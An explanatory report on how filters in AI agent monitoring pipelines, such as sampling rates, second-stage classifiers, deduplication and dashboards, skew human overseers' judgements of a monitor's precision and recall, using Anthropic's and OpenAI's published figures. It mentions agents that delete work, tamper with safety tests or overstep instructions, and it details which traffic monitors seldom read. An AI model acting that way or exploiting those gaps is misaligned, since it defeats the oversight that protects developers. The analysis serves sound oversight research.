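# How Filtering What Human Overseers See Shapes Their Trust in AI Monitors

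## What do human overseers of AI agents see, and what is held back?

An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, calling tools, writing and running code, and acting on the results, usually without a person approving each step. The companies that develop agents also use them in their own research and engineering, where an agent can do serious damage, for instance by deleting other people's work or tampering with the results of a safety test. It may do so by mistake, or because training gave it aims its developers didn't intend. Developers therefore run monitors, which are automated systems, usually other AI models, that read the transcript of an agent's run and flag anything suspicious. The transcript contains the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and any visible reasoning.

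Some human overseers read flagged transcripts and decide what to do about each one, while others decide whether the company should keep relying on the monitor. Both groups see only a small part of what the monitor reads, selected by a filter rather than at random. A filter is a rule, or a chain of rules, that determines which transcripts, flags or statistics reach a person.

### Why people cannot read everything

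The most obvious reason for holding material back from human overseers is its volume. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects figures that leading developers have published. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. Those agents produced 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. One person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all.

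Human attention also already slows the work. Anthropic reports that around 80% of a session with Claude is spent waiting for human input, and a company racing its competitors has little desire to lengthen the wait. Nearly all transcripts are harmless, so a person reading them in order would tire from reading many that didn't matter for each one that did.

AI monitors screen transcripts first, and people see only those that remain. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published figures that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of its internal coding transcripts went to people for review.

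### From traffic to a human decision

Much of this checking happens after the fact. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research group GovAI, uses "offline" monitoring to mean that monitors and people review actions the agent has already carried out. Developers also have blocking monitors, which generally stop individual actions before they take effect.

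In an offline pipeline, the monitor reads transcripts from the company's traffic, which is everything its agents do on its systems. It reads all of some kinds of traffic and samples only a small share of others. It gives each transcript it reads a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. Because there can still be far more flags than people have time to review, a second-stage filter, often another AI model, discards the flagged transcripts that look like false alarms. The rest form the queue. An overseer opens a case from the queue, perhaps starting with an AI-written summary, and decides whether to dismiss the flag, investigate further, stop the run or restrict what the agent can do.

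It can take minutes or days for a person to review an agent's behaviour. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. Anthropic reports that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days early in a deployment.

The stage at which a transcript is dropped affects whether it has a score. If sampling skipped it, no monitor read it and no score exists. If it scored below the threshold or the second stage discarded it, the company may still have a score on file and can go back to the transcript later. The overseer can't tell these cases apart, because neither transcript appears in the queue.

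### The measures

A handful of terms describe how well all this works. Suppose that agents produce 10,000 transcripts in a day, 10 of them truly harmful.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of all transcripts that are truly harmful | 10 of 10,000, or 0.1% |
| Recall | The share of truly harmful transcripts that the monitor flags | The monitor flags 8 of the 10: 80% |
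| End-to-end recall | The share of truly harmful transcripts that reach the overseer after every filter | 4 of the 10 reach the overseer: 40% |
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags | The monitor flags 100 of the 9,990: about 1% |
| Precision of the flags | The share of flagged transcripts that are truly harmful | 8 of 108: about 7% |
| Precision of the queue | The share of displayed transcripts that are truly harmful | 4 of the 5 in the queue: 80% |
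| Calibration | The match between an overseer's stated probabilities and actual frequencies | Of the cases that the overseer calls 30% likely to be harmful, 30% are |

Recall is easy to confuse with end-to-end recall, and published figures have tended to cover recall. Developers test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to include harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. GovAI found that Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts passed the later filters and reached a person. In the example above, the first rate is 80% and the second is 40%.

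Measured recall also depends on which harmful transcripts are counted. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is a recall of 100% on those transcripts. But GovAI points out that if employees notice only the obvious cases, this figure is weak evidence of how well the monitor catches subtle ones.

The queue's precision is the only measure in the table that an overseer can calculate from the queue alone, and only if the overseer's verdicts are correct. The base rate and both kinds of recall depend on the total number of harmful transcripts, which nobody knows in live traffic.

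### Two judgements

Overseers judge whether the case in front of them is harmful and whether they can rely on the monitor that sent it.

The distinction has a close relative in wider work on human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which people monitor the system and intervene when they need to. They divide it into layers. In real-time oversight, a person halts, changes or overrides a single output, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight concerns the system as a whole: a designer watches its behaviour over many cases, notices that its performance is drifting, and retrains it. (A further layer, compliance oversight, enforces regulations and contracts.)

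A monitor is itself an AI system, so judging one of its verdicts is different from judging how reliable it is overall. The evidence for judging a single verdict is mostly in the transcript. A reviewer can read what the agent did, check the surrounding code and ask the employee who started the run. The monitor's reliability depends on what share of harmful transcripts it flags and what share of harmless ones it flags by mistake, and most of the transcripts needed to measure this never reach the reviewer's queue. A reviewer could get every verdict right for a year and still not know whether the monitor catches nine in ten harmful transcripts or one in ten.

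The second judgement has higher stakes. If overseers trust a poor monitor, the company may give its agents more access because it believes it has protection that it lacks. This is plausible because monitors and agents are often similar models and, as Pistillo and colleagues note, may share blind spots. Too little trust can also do harm, since the company may scrap a monitor that works or use its reviewers' time on checks it does not need.

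Different people often make the two judgements. Gaube and colleagues observe that organisations may divide oversight among an operator who watches single outputs, a domain expert who reviews borderline cases and developers who analyse behaviour over time. Whoever decides to keep a monitor in service may therefore never open a transcript. That person relies on totals or on the impressions of colleagues who read the queue, and the same filters have shaped both.

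### The common filters

The simplest filter is a threshold. If the monitor scores transcripts for suspicion from 0 to 100 and flags those scoring 80 or more, raising the threshold to 90 spares reviewers some false alarms but can also miss some harmful transcripts. Recall and the false-positive rate therefore tend to fall together.

A team with a fixed amount of reading time may review the highest-scoring transcripts, say the top 50 each week. The cut-off score then depends on that week's traffic, so the same transcript, with a score of 85, may be reviewed in a quiet week but not in a busy one.

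Second-stage models reread the transcripts the monitor has flagged and discard apparent false alarms. A good one greatly raises the queue's precision. But it reads only flagged transcripts, so it cannot recover anything the monitor missed, and each harmful transcript it discards by mistake lowers end-to-end recall further.

Deduplication groups similar flags and shows the reviewer one from each group, which saves a lot of tedious reading. But if 400 agents do the same odd thing, the reviewer reads about it once, and a widespread behavior looks like a single event unless the flag includes the count.

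Sampling by traffic type happens earlier, before the monitor reads anything. A developer might have the monitor read every transcript from coding agents and one in a hundred from a quieter source. The mix of cases in the queue then depends on those rates as well as on what the agents did. A source may produce few flags because its agents behave well or because the monitor seldom reads its transcripts.

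Some overseers see no individual cases, only summaries such as the week's flag count, the share of flags that reviewers dismissed, or an AI-written digest. Summaries can cover far more activity than a queue of transcripts, but they don't let overseers check whether a flag was justified, and they reflect every earlier filtering choice. Real pipelines apply several of these filters in sequence.

### A real pipeline: Anthropic's internal monitoring

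GovAI knew of only two developers that had published anything about offline monitoring, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic describes its monitoring in its Risk Reports, which periodically assess the catastrophic risks its models might pose. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and had appendix sections on the monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A second followed on 14 August.

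*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's commentary on the August report, gives the report's sampling rates. According to the commentary, two Claude models monitor internal traffic offline. Claude Opus 4.6 reads only completions, the text the agent wrote, while Claude Opus 4.8 also reads the prompt, which contains the agent's instructions.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share that the monitor reads |
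|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking completions from common agent scaffolds | Completion only | All |
| Extended-thinking completions with tool-use markers | Completion only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding-agent scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with tool-use markers | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, not consistently |

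A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent, and extended thinking is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Tool-use markers are text showing that the model was calling tools, and API traffic reaches the model through its programming interface. The monitoring rates broadly rise with the scope for harm. They are highest where an agent is using tools and lowest where a model may only be producing text. The categories overlap, and roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds go through the fuller monitor at some point.

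Sampling limits end-to-end recall, however good the monitor is. If a monitor reads a random 5% of a stream and nothing else covers that stream, then on average at most 5% of the stream's harmful transcripts can reach a person. This limit applies to individual transcripts, but a recurring behaviour has more chances to be sampled. If it appears in 20 transcripts, each with an independent 5% chance of selection, the probability that the monitor reads at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Sampling at low rates is therefore much better suited to finding recurring behaviours than rare, one-off acts.

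Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, according to Pistillo and colleagues. A second stage filters out false positives, AI models summarise the rest, and about 50 transcripts a week go to people. ai.rud.is identifies these readers as researchers in AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be misaligned.

Together, the figures mean that one flag in 2,000 reaches a person. They also imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read between one in a million and one in two million. Both ratios are rough because they combine numbers from two Anthropic publications, and they cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

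The pipeline could be working well even with a ratio of that size, because nearly all of the other 99,950 flags each week may be false alarms that the second stage is right to discard. But the 50 remaining cases would look much the same if it had wrongly discarded a few hundred of the others. Test results could settle the matter, but Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as stating in August that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarisation and human review steps.

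Some of the rates in the table may already be out of date. The August report covered February to July 2026, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has expanded offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agentic use of its frontier models.

An overseer at Anthropic sees about 50 transcripts a week, plus whatever the company discloses about the rest. Apart from outright failures, such as an eleven-month lapse in which contractor traffic that should have raised flags never reached review, everything missing from the queue was held back by a filter working as designed. Overseers will still use what they see to judge how often agents misbehave and how much of that misbehavior the monitor catches. How do filters distort that judgment? Disclosure rules are fixed requirements about what overseers must be able to see and know, including facts about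 the filter itself. Which of these rules would keep overseers' judgment accurate at a workload they can manage?

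## How does a filter change what the visible cases say about the monitor?

A simple calculation illustrates how filters distort an overseer's judgement. Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts in a week, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. A second-stage filter rereads these 1,079 flags and passes 75% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, which leaves a queue of 60 harmful cases and 20 harmless ones. Assume the overseer reads all 80 and judges every one correctly.

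| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| The monitor's flags | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| The queue | 60 | 20 | 75% |

This pipeline finds harmful transcripts quite well. The overseer reads only 80 transcripts, fewer than one in a thousand, and 60 of them are harmful, out of 100 harmful transcripts in total. But using the same 80 cases to judge the monitor causes problems.

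### Three mistaken conclusions

Only 7.4% of the monitor's flags are right, but three in four cases in the queue are harmful because the second-stage filter removed 979 of the 999 false alarms. An overseer who doesn't know this would think the monitor is right three times in four. The mistake becomes serious if the company uses the monitor's flags for something else, such as stopping agents automatically. The overseer would expect a quarter of those stops to be errors, but 93% would be.

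Recall looks perfect in the queue. The monitor flagged all 60 harmful transcripts there, but only flagged transcripts can enter the queue, so even a poor monitor would score 100% on this count. The monitor's true recall is 80%, and end-to-end recall is 60%. Of the 40 harmful transcripts that the overseer never sees, the monitor missed 20 and the second stage discarded the other 20.

An overseer can estimate the base rate too high or too low. Harmful transcripts make up 75% of the queue, which is 750 times their true rate of 0.1%. Few people would say outright that three quarters of all transcripts are harmful, but someone who reads only the queue may come away thinking that agents misbehave a lot. Whether people actually make this error is a question for experiments. A more careful overseer divides the 60 confirmed cases by the week's 100,000 transcripts and gets 0.06%. This is much closer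 but still two fifths too low, because it counts the 40 unseen harmful transcripts as harmless.

The careful estimate equals the true base rate multiplied by end-to-end recall, so a worse monitor makes the agents look better behaved. Suppose the monitor's recall drops from 80% to 40%, perhaps because a new model writes in a style the monitor handles poorly. The next week's queue would hold 30 harmful cases and 20 harmless ones. The counts would be the same if the monitor's recall stayed at 80% and the agents improved, producing 50 harmful transcripts instead of 100. The overseer therefore can't tell from the counts whether the monitor needs repair or the agents have improved.

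### The formulas

The base rate is *b*, and the monitor has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. The later filters pass a share *s* of true flags and a share *t* of false flags.

| Quantity | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the flags | *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*) | 7.4% |
| Precision of the queue | *brs* / (*brs* + (1 − *b*)*ft*) | 75% |
| End-to-end recall | *rs* | 60% |
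| Confirmed cases as a share of all transcripts | *brs* | 0.06% |

The second formula is easier to grasp as odds, meaning the number of harmful cases for each harmless one:

odds in the queue = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *r*/*f* × *s*/*t*

In the example, the odds start at 1 to 999. The monitor multiplies them by 80 and the second stage multiplies them by 37.5, which brings them to about 3 to 1, a probability of about 75%.

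The queue's precision depends only on the ratio of *s* to *t*, but end-to-end recall depends on *s* itself. If a much harsher second stage passed 7.5% of the true flags and 0.2% of the false ones, the queue would hold six harmful cases and two harmless ones. Its precision would still be 75%, but end-to-end recall would fall to 6%.

The overseer can't detect this from the length of the queue either, unless they already know how many harmful transcripts to expect. If 1,000 transcripts were harmful and the monitor flagged only 8% of them, the second stage would receive 80 true flags and pass 60 to the overseer, along with about 20 false alarms. The overseer could judge every transcript in that queue correctly and still have no sign that 940 harmful ones were missing.

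Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measured error rates for a real filter of this kind. In auto mode, an AI classifier approves or blocks the coding agent's riskier actions before they run, in place of the user. A quick first stage errs towards blocking. A second stage rereads the actions the first has flagged, reasons about them at more length, and clears those that look like false alarms. The second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, but it raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

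These figures imply that the second stage upheld about 89% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, which multiplies the odds that a flagged action is dangerous by about 19. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, precision would rise from 1.1% after the first stage to 17% after the second, while recall would fall from 93% to 83%. Someone who saw only the final blocks would notice the better precision but not the extra misses.

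### Rare events and false alarms

The same arithmetic came up in computer security decades ago. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered software that reads a computer system's logs and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 records in a million, or 0.002%. These numbers were reasonable guesses, because real figures were hard to get.

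| Recall | False-positive rate | Precision of the alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | About 2% |

The harmless records outnumber the others by about 50,000 to 1, so even a tiny false-positive rate yields as many false alarms as true ones. Reducing recall by 30 points lowers precision by only 8 points, while a hundredfold rise in the false-positive rate makes the alarms nearly useless. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor for such a system. In the published results he reviewed, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than he thought necessary.

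This explains why developers add a second stage. For the monitor in the example to reach 75% precision on its own, with recall still at 80%, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.027%, or one harmless transcript in 3,700. Axelsson expected that people who got mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm, so a developer has good reason to filter. But his figures also show that precision reveals little about recall. An overseer who is pleased with the quality of the alarms could be seeing output from a detector that catches every intrusion or from one that misses 30% of them.

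Axelsson also calculated that a record that sets off no alarm has a close to 100% chance of being harmless, whatever the detector's recall, because nearly all records are harmless. The monitor in the example leaves 98,921 transcripts unflagged, of which 20 are harmful, so 99.98% are harmless. With the monitor switched off, 99.9% of unflagged transcripts would still be harmless. A manager who reads a few dozen unflagged transcripts and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned almost nothing about the monitor's recall.

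### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing whether a patient has the disease. Often only some patients get the reference standard, and the test's own result helps decide which, so researchers can end up judging the test mainly by the cases it picks out. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call the resulting error partial verification bias. One of their examples is a scan for cancer that has spread from the oesophagus. Doctors can biopsy a hotspot on the scan, but if the scan is clear, they have no spot to biopsy.

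Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe an invented screening programme of 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have cancer. The scan looks normal in the other 400, of whom 40 have a biopsy and 5 are found to have cancer. If researchers count only patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, so its sensitivity (the medical term for recall) seems to be 91%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, seems to be 58%.

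In 1983 the statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a way to correct this. Their method assumes that, within each group, the patients who had biopsies resemble those who didn't. Two thirds of the biopsies in the abnormal group found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans probably have it. One in eight biopsies in the normal group found cancer, which suggests that 50 of those 400 patients have it. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%, and its specificity is 91%. The uncorrected figures had wrongly shown a higher sensitivity than specificity.

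Corrections to real data can be just as large. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, reanalysed a study of diaphanography, which shines light through the breast to look for cancer. Only 88 of its 900 patients had a biopsy. The test's sensitivity was 78.8% among those 88 and 29.2% after the Begg and Greenes correction. In a study of liver scans, where about half of the patients had the reference test, the correction lowered sensitivity only from 89.5% to 83.6%.

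Researchers have often failed to notice the problem in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

An overseer who sees only the queue of flagged transcripts is worse off than any of these researchers. The doctors in the screening example took biopsies from 40 patients with normal scans, and the correction scales up from those 40. The queue contains no unflagged transcripts, so there is nothing to scale up. Adding a handful would still leave the estimate imprecise, because a single case can move it by ten percentage points or more. Cronin and Vickers show that if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. With one cancer it would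 have been 87%, and with none 100%. Monitoring still has one advantage over the cancer scan, because people can read an unflagged transcript, but the cost stops them from doing so.

Partial verification still allows an unbiased estimate of a test's precision, the share of patients with positive results who have the disease, if the test result alone determines who gets the reference standard. De Groot and colleagues explain that the patients with positive results who get it are then a fair sample of everyone with a positive result. The estimate becomes biased when doctors also use other information, such as symptoms, to decide who gets it. A second-stage filter also uses other information when it rereads the transcripts, which is why precision appears to be 75% in the example's queue.

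The company could have sent the overseer 80 flags picked at random. About six of them would have been harmful, and the overseer would have had a roughly accurate idea of the monitor's precision. But the overseer would also have missed about 54 of the 60 harmful transcripts in the filtered queue, so random selection is a poor choice for a company that mainly wants to find harmful transcripts.

### Different filters, different errors

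The second-stage filter in the example makes the monitor look better than it is, but other filters can make the same monitor look worse. The table below uses illustrative counts, with the monitor's true precision at 7.4% and its true recall at 80% throughout.

| What the overseer sees | Example | Apparent precision | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only | The top 50 flags, 40 of them harmful | 80%, too high | 100%, too high |
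| Borderline cases only | 200 flags just above the threshold, 4 of them harmful, and 200 unflagged transcripts just below it, 3 of them harmful | 2%, too low | 4 of 7, or 57%, too low |
| Cases where two equally good monitors disagree | 16 harmful and 989 harmless transcripts that only this monitor flags, and equal numbers that only the other one flags | 1.6%, too low | 16 of 32, or 50%, too low |
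| Incidents discovered by other routes only | 10 harmful incidents that employees noticed | No estimate, since no case is harmless | Anything from 0% to 100% |

High scores tend to go to blatant cases, which any monitor would get right, so showing overseers only those cases can make the monitor look better than it is. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly warns in its guidance on diagnostic tests that leaving out difficult cases gives an overly optimistic picture of how a device performs. Showing only borderline cases has the opposite effect. A company may have a good reason to do this, since human judgement adds most where the monitor is unsure, but the overseer then sees the monitor only where it does little better than guessing.

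Reviewers often examine transcripts on which two monitors disagree, because at least one monitor must be wrong. But a reviewer who sees only these disagreements can't tell how much the monitors catch. If two monitors have the same recall, each flags half of the harmful transcripts on which they disagree, so each appears to catch half, whether their actual recall is 8% or 80%.

The overseer can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that the monitors are right whenever they agree. The FDA guidance warns against doing this with medical tests, and gives an example in which 220 patients take both a new test and an imperfect older one. The results differ for nine patients, and a definitive test shows that the new test was right about eight of them. If every agreement counts as correct, the new test seems to have caught 45 of 46 sick patients, or 98%. In fact 51 patients are sick, and the new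 test caught 44 of them, or 86%. The two tests had missed six of the same sick patients. Two AI monitors with similar training could easily miss the same cases too.

When incidents come to light by other routes, the monitor's apparent recall depends on the route. If employees report mainly the obvious failures, recall will look too high, as may be true of OpenAI's figure of 100%. Anthropic's 52 test actions similarly came from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the 17% that the monitor missed may understate the share it misses among dangerous actions that nobody noticed. But an overseer who hears of incidents only when the monitor has failed to catch them will see a recall of 0%, even if the monitor is excellent.

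### A comparison among flagged sessions

The meaning of a comparison Anthropic published in August 2026 depends on this arithmetic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, for most individual and team subscribers, the classifier would replace users' one-by-one approval of the agent's actions. To support the change, Anthropic compared manually approved and auto-mode sessions from May and June. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 is something like deleting rows from a production database. At that level or above, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions.

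These percentages make manual approval look about 2.6 times as dangerous as auto mode, but they cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. They are therefore precision figures for two separate queues. Anthropic discloses the restriction, but also presents the result as a sign that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions, which is a claim about all sessions.

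Generalizing from flagged sessions to all sessions also requires knowing, for each mode, the share of sessions the pipeline flags and the pipeline's recall.

harmful share of all sessions = share flagged × harmful share of flagged sessions ÷ recall

The announcement gives neither number, so the table below uses invented ones. Every row assumes 100,000 sessions in each mode and uses Anthropic's figures of 6.3% and 2.4%.

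| Share flagged (manual, auto) | Pipeline's recall (manual, auto) | Harmful manual sessions | Harmful auto-mode sessions | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1% | 80%, 80% | 79 | 30 | 2.6 |
| 1%, 3% | 80%, 80% | 79 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 1%, 1% | 80%, 30% | 79 | 80 | 1.0 |
| 2%, 1% | 80%, 80% | 158 | 30 | 5.3 |

The published ratio carries over in the first row, where the pipeline treats both modes alike, and more generally whenever the flagged share and the recall differ between the modes by the same factor. In the second row auto mode is slightly more dangerous, and in the third the two modes are equally dangerous. In the last row, Anthropic's figures understate the advantage of auto mode by half.

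All of these rows are plausible. Anthropic recommends auto mode for long stretches of unattended work, and a longer session gives the pipeline more chances to flag something harmless. The extra false alarms would lower the harmful share of flagged auto-mode sessions without making anyone safer, as in the second row. The third row could arise because the auto-mode classifier blocks the obvious harm first. The remaining harm may be the kind that AI models tend to overlook, so the safety pipeline may miss it too. But the same blocking could also leave the pipeline with less to flag in auto mode, which would be closer to the last row.

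Anthropic adds that the gap held at every severity level it tested. That does little to rule out extra false alarms as an explanation, because they would lower the auto-mode figure by the same proportion at every level.

Even with equal flagging rates and equal recall, the sessions might differ in what people used the agent for. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users who follow that advice do their riskiest work in manual mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in the work rather than the method of approval.

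The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode is safer. The same announcement includes better evidence, such as a controlled study with paid testers in which no safety pipeline chose the cases. Anthropic could make the comparison far more informative by publishing the number of sessions in each mode and how many the pipeline flagged. Measuring the pipeline's recall in each mode would take more work, since somebody would have to look for harm in the sessions it didn't flag.

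## Would an overseer who knew the filter still be misled?

A filter does not mislead an overseer who knows exactly how it works and reasons correctly, but the overseer may learn very little from it. The pipeline in the previous section left a queue of 60 harmful cases and 20 harmless ones, which made the monitor look right three times in four. An overseer who knows that the second stage passes 75% of true flags and 2% of false ones can work out the true precision of the monitor's flags. The 60 harmful cases imply about 80 true flags and the 20 harmless cases imply about 1,000 false ones, so the precision is about 7.4%.

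Recall is harder to judge from the queue. If the number of harmful cases in the queue halves one week, even an overseer who knows the filter can't tell whether the monitor has got worse or the agents have improved. An overseer who thought the two explanations equally likely beforehand should still think so afterwards. They would be calibrated, because each explanation would be true in about half of such weeks, but they would have learned nothing from the queue about which one is true that week.

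An overseer can therefore be calibrated without being informed. If 30% of monitors are adequate, someone who gives every monitor a 30% chance of being adequate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are. An overseer who reasons correctly becomes miscalibrated only when they don't know about the filter, misunderstand it or ignore it.

### Ignoring the filter

The Monty Hall puzzle is the best-known case of this mistake. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a switch to the remaining door. That door is twice as likely to hide the prize as the one the contestant picked, because the host never opens the prize door and so his choice carries information. Many people miss this and think the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the prize.

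In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) explain that the contestant has left out the protocol, the rule the host uses to decide what to reveal, and that including it gives the right answer. Leaving out the protocol does no harm if every possible truth that fits the report was equally likely to produce that report, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. They show that this condition does not often hold.

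A random sample of flags meets this condition because true and false flags are equally likely to be selected. The overseer can then estimate the monitor's precision from the sample. The second-stage filter fails the condition because it passes true flags at 37.5 times the rate of false ones.

Sometimes the overseer knows that a filter exists but not what it does. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) illustrates the difficulty with a die. Someone rolls it and tells you either that the result is 1, 2, 3 or 4, or that it is 3, 4, 5 or 6. If you hear the first statement, the right probabilities depend on how the speaker chooses when both statements are true. A speaker who chooses at random will make the first statement half as often after a 3 or a 4 as after a 1 or a 2, so the probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. A speaker who always chooses the second statement would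 never make the first one after a 3 or a 4. Whatever the speaker's habit, giving each of the four numbers in a statement a probability of 1/4 will be wrong for at least one of the two statements.

### Signals and beliefs

Economists call the study of these problems information design. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019), a survey of the field, describes a designer who can't change the outcomes or force anyone to act, but can influence people by choosing what they learn. The designer, or sender, first fixes a rule for what the receiver will observe. The receiver then sees what the rule produces, updates their beliefs and acts.

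The rule is a signal structure, which lists the possible signals and gives the probability of each one in each state of the world. For a monitoring dashboard, the states could be "the monitor is adequate" and "the monitor is inadequate", and the signals could be green and red. The structure is complete once someone specifies how often green appears in each state.

If a receiver knows how the signal is generated and updates correctly, the average of their possible updated beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal their starting belief, or prior. This rule is called Bayes plausibility. Otherwise, the receiver could predict which way the signal would move their belief on average, and should already have adjusted it. For example, suppose the prior is 0.3 and a green light, which appears in 60% of cases, raises it to 0.5. A red light, which appears in the other 40%, must then lower it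 to 0, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves that correct updating requires only that the receiver's beliefs average to the prior. Some signal structure can produce any distribution of beliefs that meets this condition, so the sender has a lot of room to influence what the receiver believes.

### A dashboard designed to win reliance

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that probability reaches at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must report whatever they reveal.

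The same numbers can describe an overseer who gives a monitor a 0.3 chance of being adequate and will keep relying on it only if that chance rises to 0.5 or more. The team that runs the dashboard wants the overseer to rely on the monitor as often as possible. With no dashboard, the overseer would never rely on it. With a dashboard that always showed whether the monitor was adequate, the overseer would rely on it 30% of the time.

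The team can do better by showing a green light whenever the monitor is adequate and also 3/7 of the time when it isn't. Out of 100 monitors, 30 are adequate and all get green. Of the 70 inadequate ones, 30 get green and 40 get red. Half of the 60 monitors that get green are adequate, so an overseer who knows the rule and sees green puts the probability that the monitor is adequate at exactly 0.5, which is just enough to rely on it. The overseer relies on all 60 while knowing that only 30 are adequate.

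An overseer who takes green at face value assigns a probability of 1 instead of 0.5. Their average belief is then 0.6, twice the true figure of 0.3. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) includes a similar contrast between naive and sophisticated readers in a model of information design. Laboratory tests of disclosure can measure how many people fall into each group.

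The table compares the possibilities for 100 monitors. The last column shows the average squared gap between the overseer's belief and the truth, where an adequate monitor counts as 1 and an inadequate one as 0.

| What the overseer sees | Beliefs | Monitors relied on | Right decisions | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dashboard | Always 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 0.21 |
| The team's dashboard, rule known | 0.5 or 0 | 60 | 70 | 0.15 |
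| The team's dashboard, at face value | 1 or 0 | 60 | 70 | 0.30 |
| Green every time, at face value | Always 1 | 100 | 30 | 0.70 |
| The truth every time | 1 or 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |

An overseer who knows the rule has calibrated beliefs but makes no more right decisions than with no dashboard. One who takes green at face value makes the same decisions, but has less accurate beliefs than someone who never looked. Worse, the team could show that overseer green every time. If the overseer knows the rule, Bayes plausibility caps reliance at 60%, the prior divided by the belief the overseer requires before relying on the monitor.

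The cap gives overseers a reason to set a high standard. Suppose an overseer required a belief of 0.9 that a monitor is adequate before relying on it. To get the overseer to rely on the monitor at all, the team would have to cut the share of inadequate monitors that receive a green light from 3/7 to 1/21. Even then, the overseer would rely on the monitor only a third of the time.

Independent evidence can also limit the team's influence. In an example from Bergemann and Morris, a government that wants a firm to invest has less influence if the firm has information of its own. But the firm's information reduces that influence only if it is strong enough to change the firm's action by itself. Suppose the overseer runs a check that is right 80% of the time in either state. The team can then get the overseer to rely on the monitor in at most 50% of cases instead of 60%, even if it sees the result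 of the check before choosing a colour. At 90% accuracy, the limit is 40%. A check that is right less than 70% of the time doesn't change the limit, because even a good result would leave the overseer's belief below 0.5.

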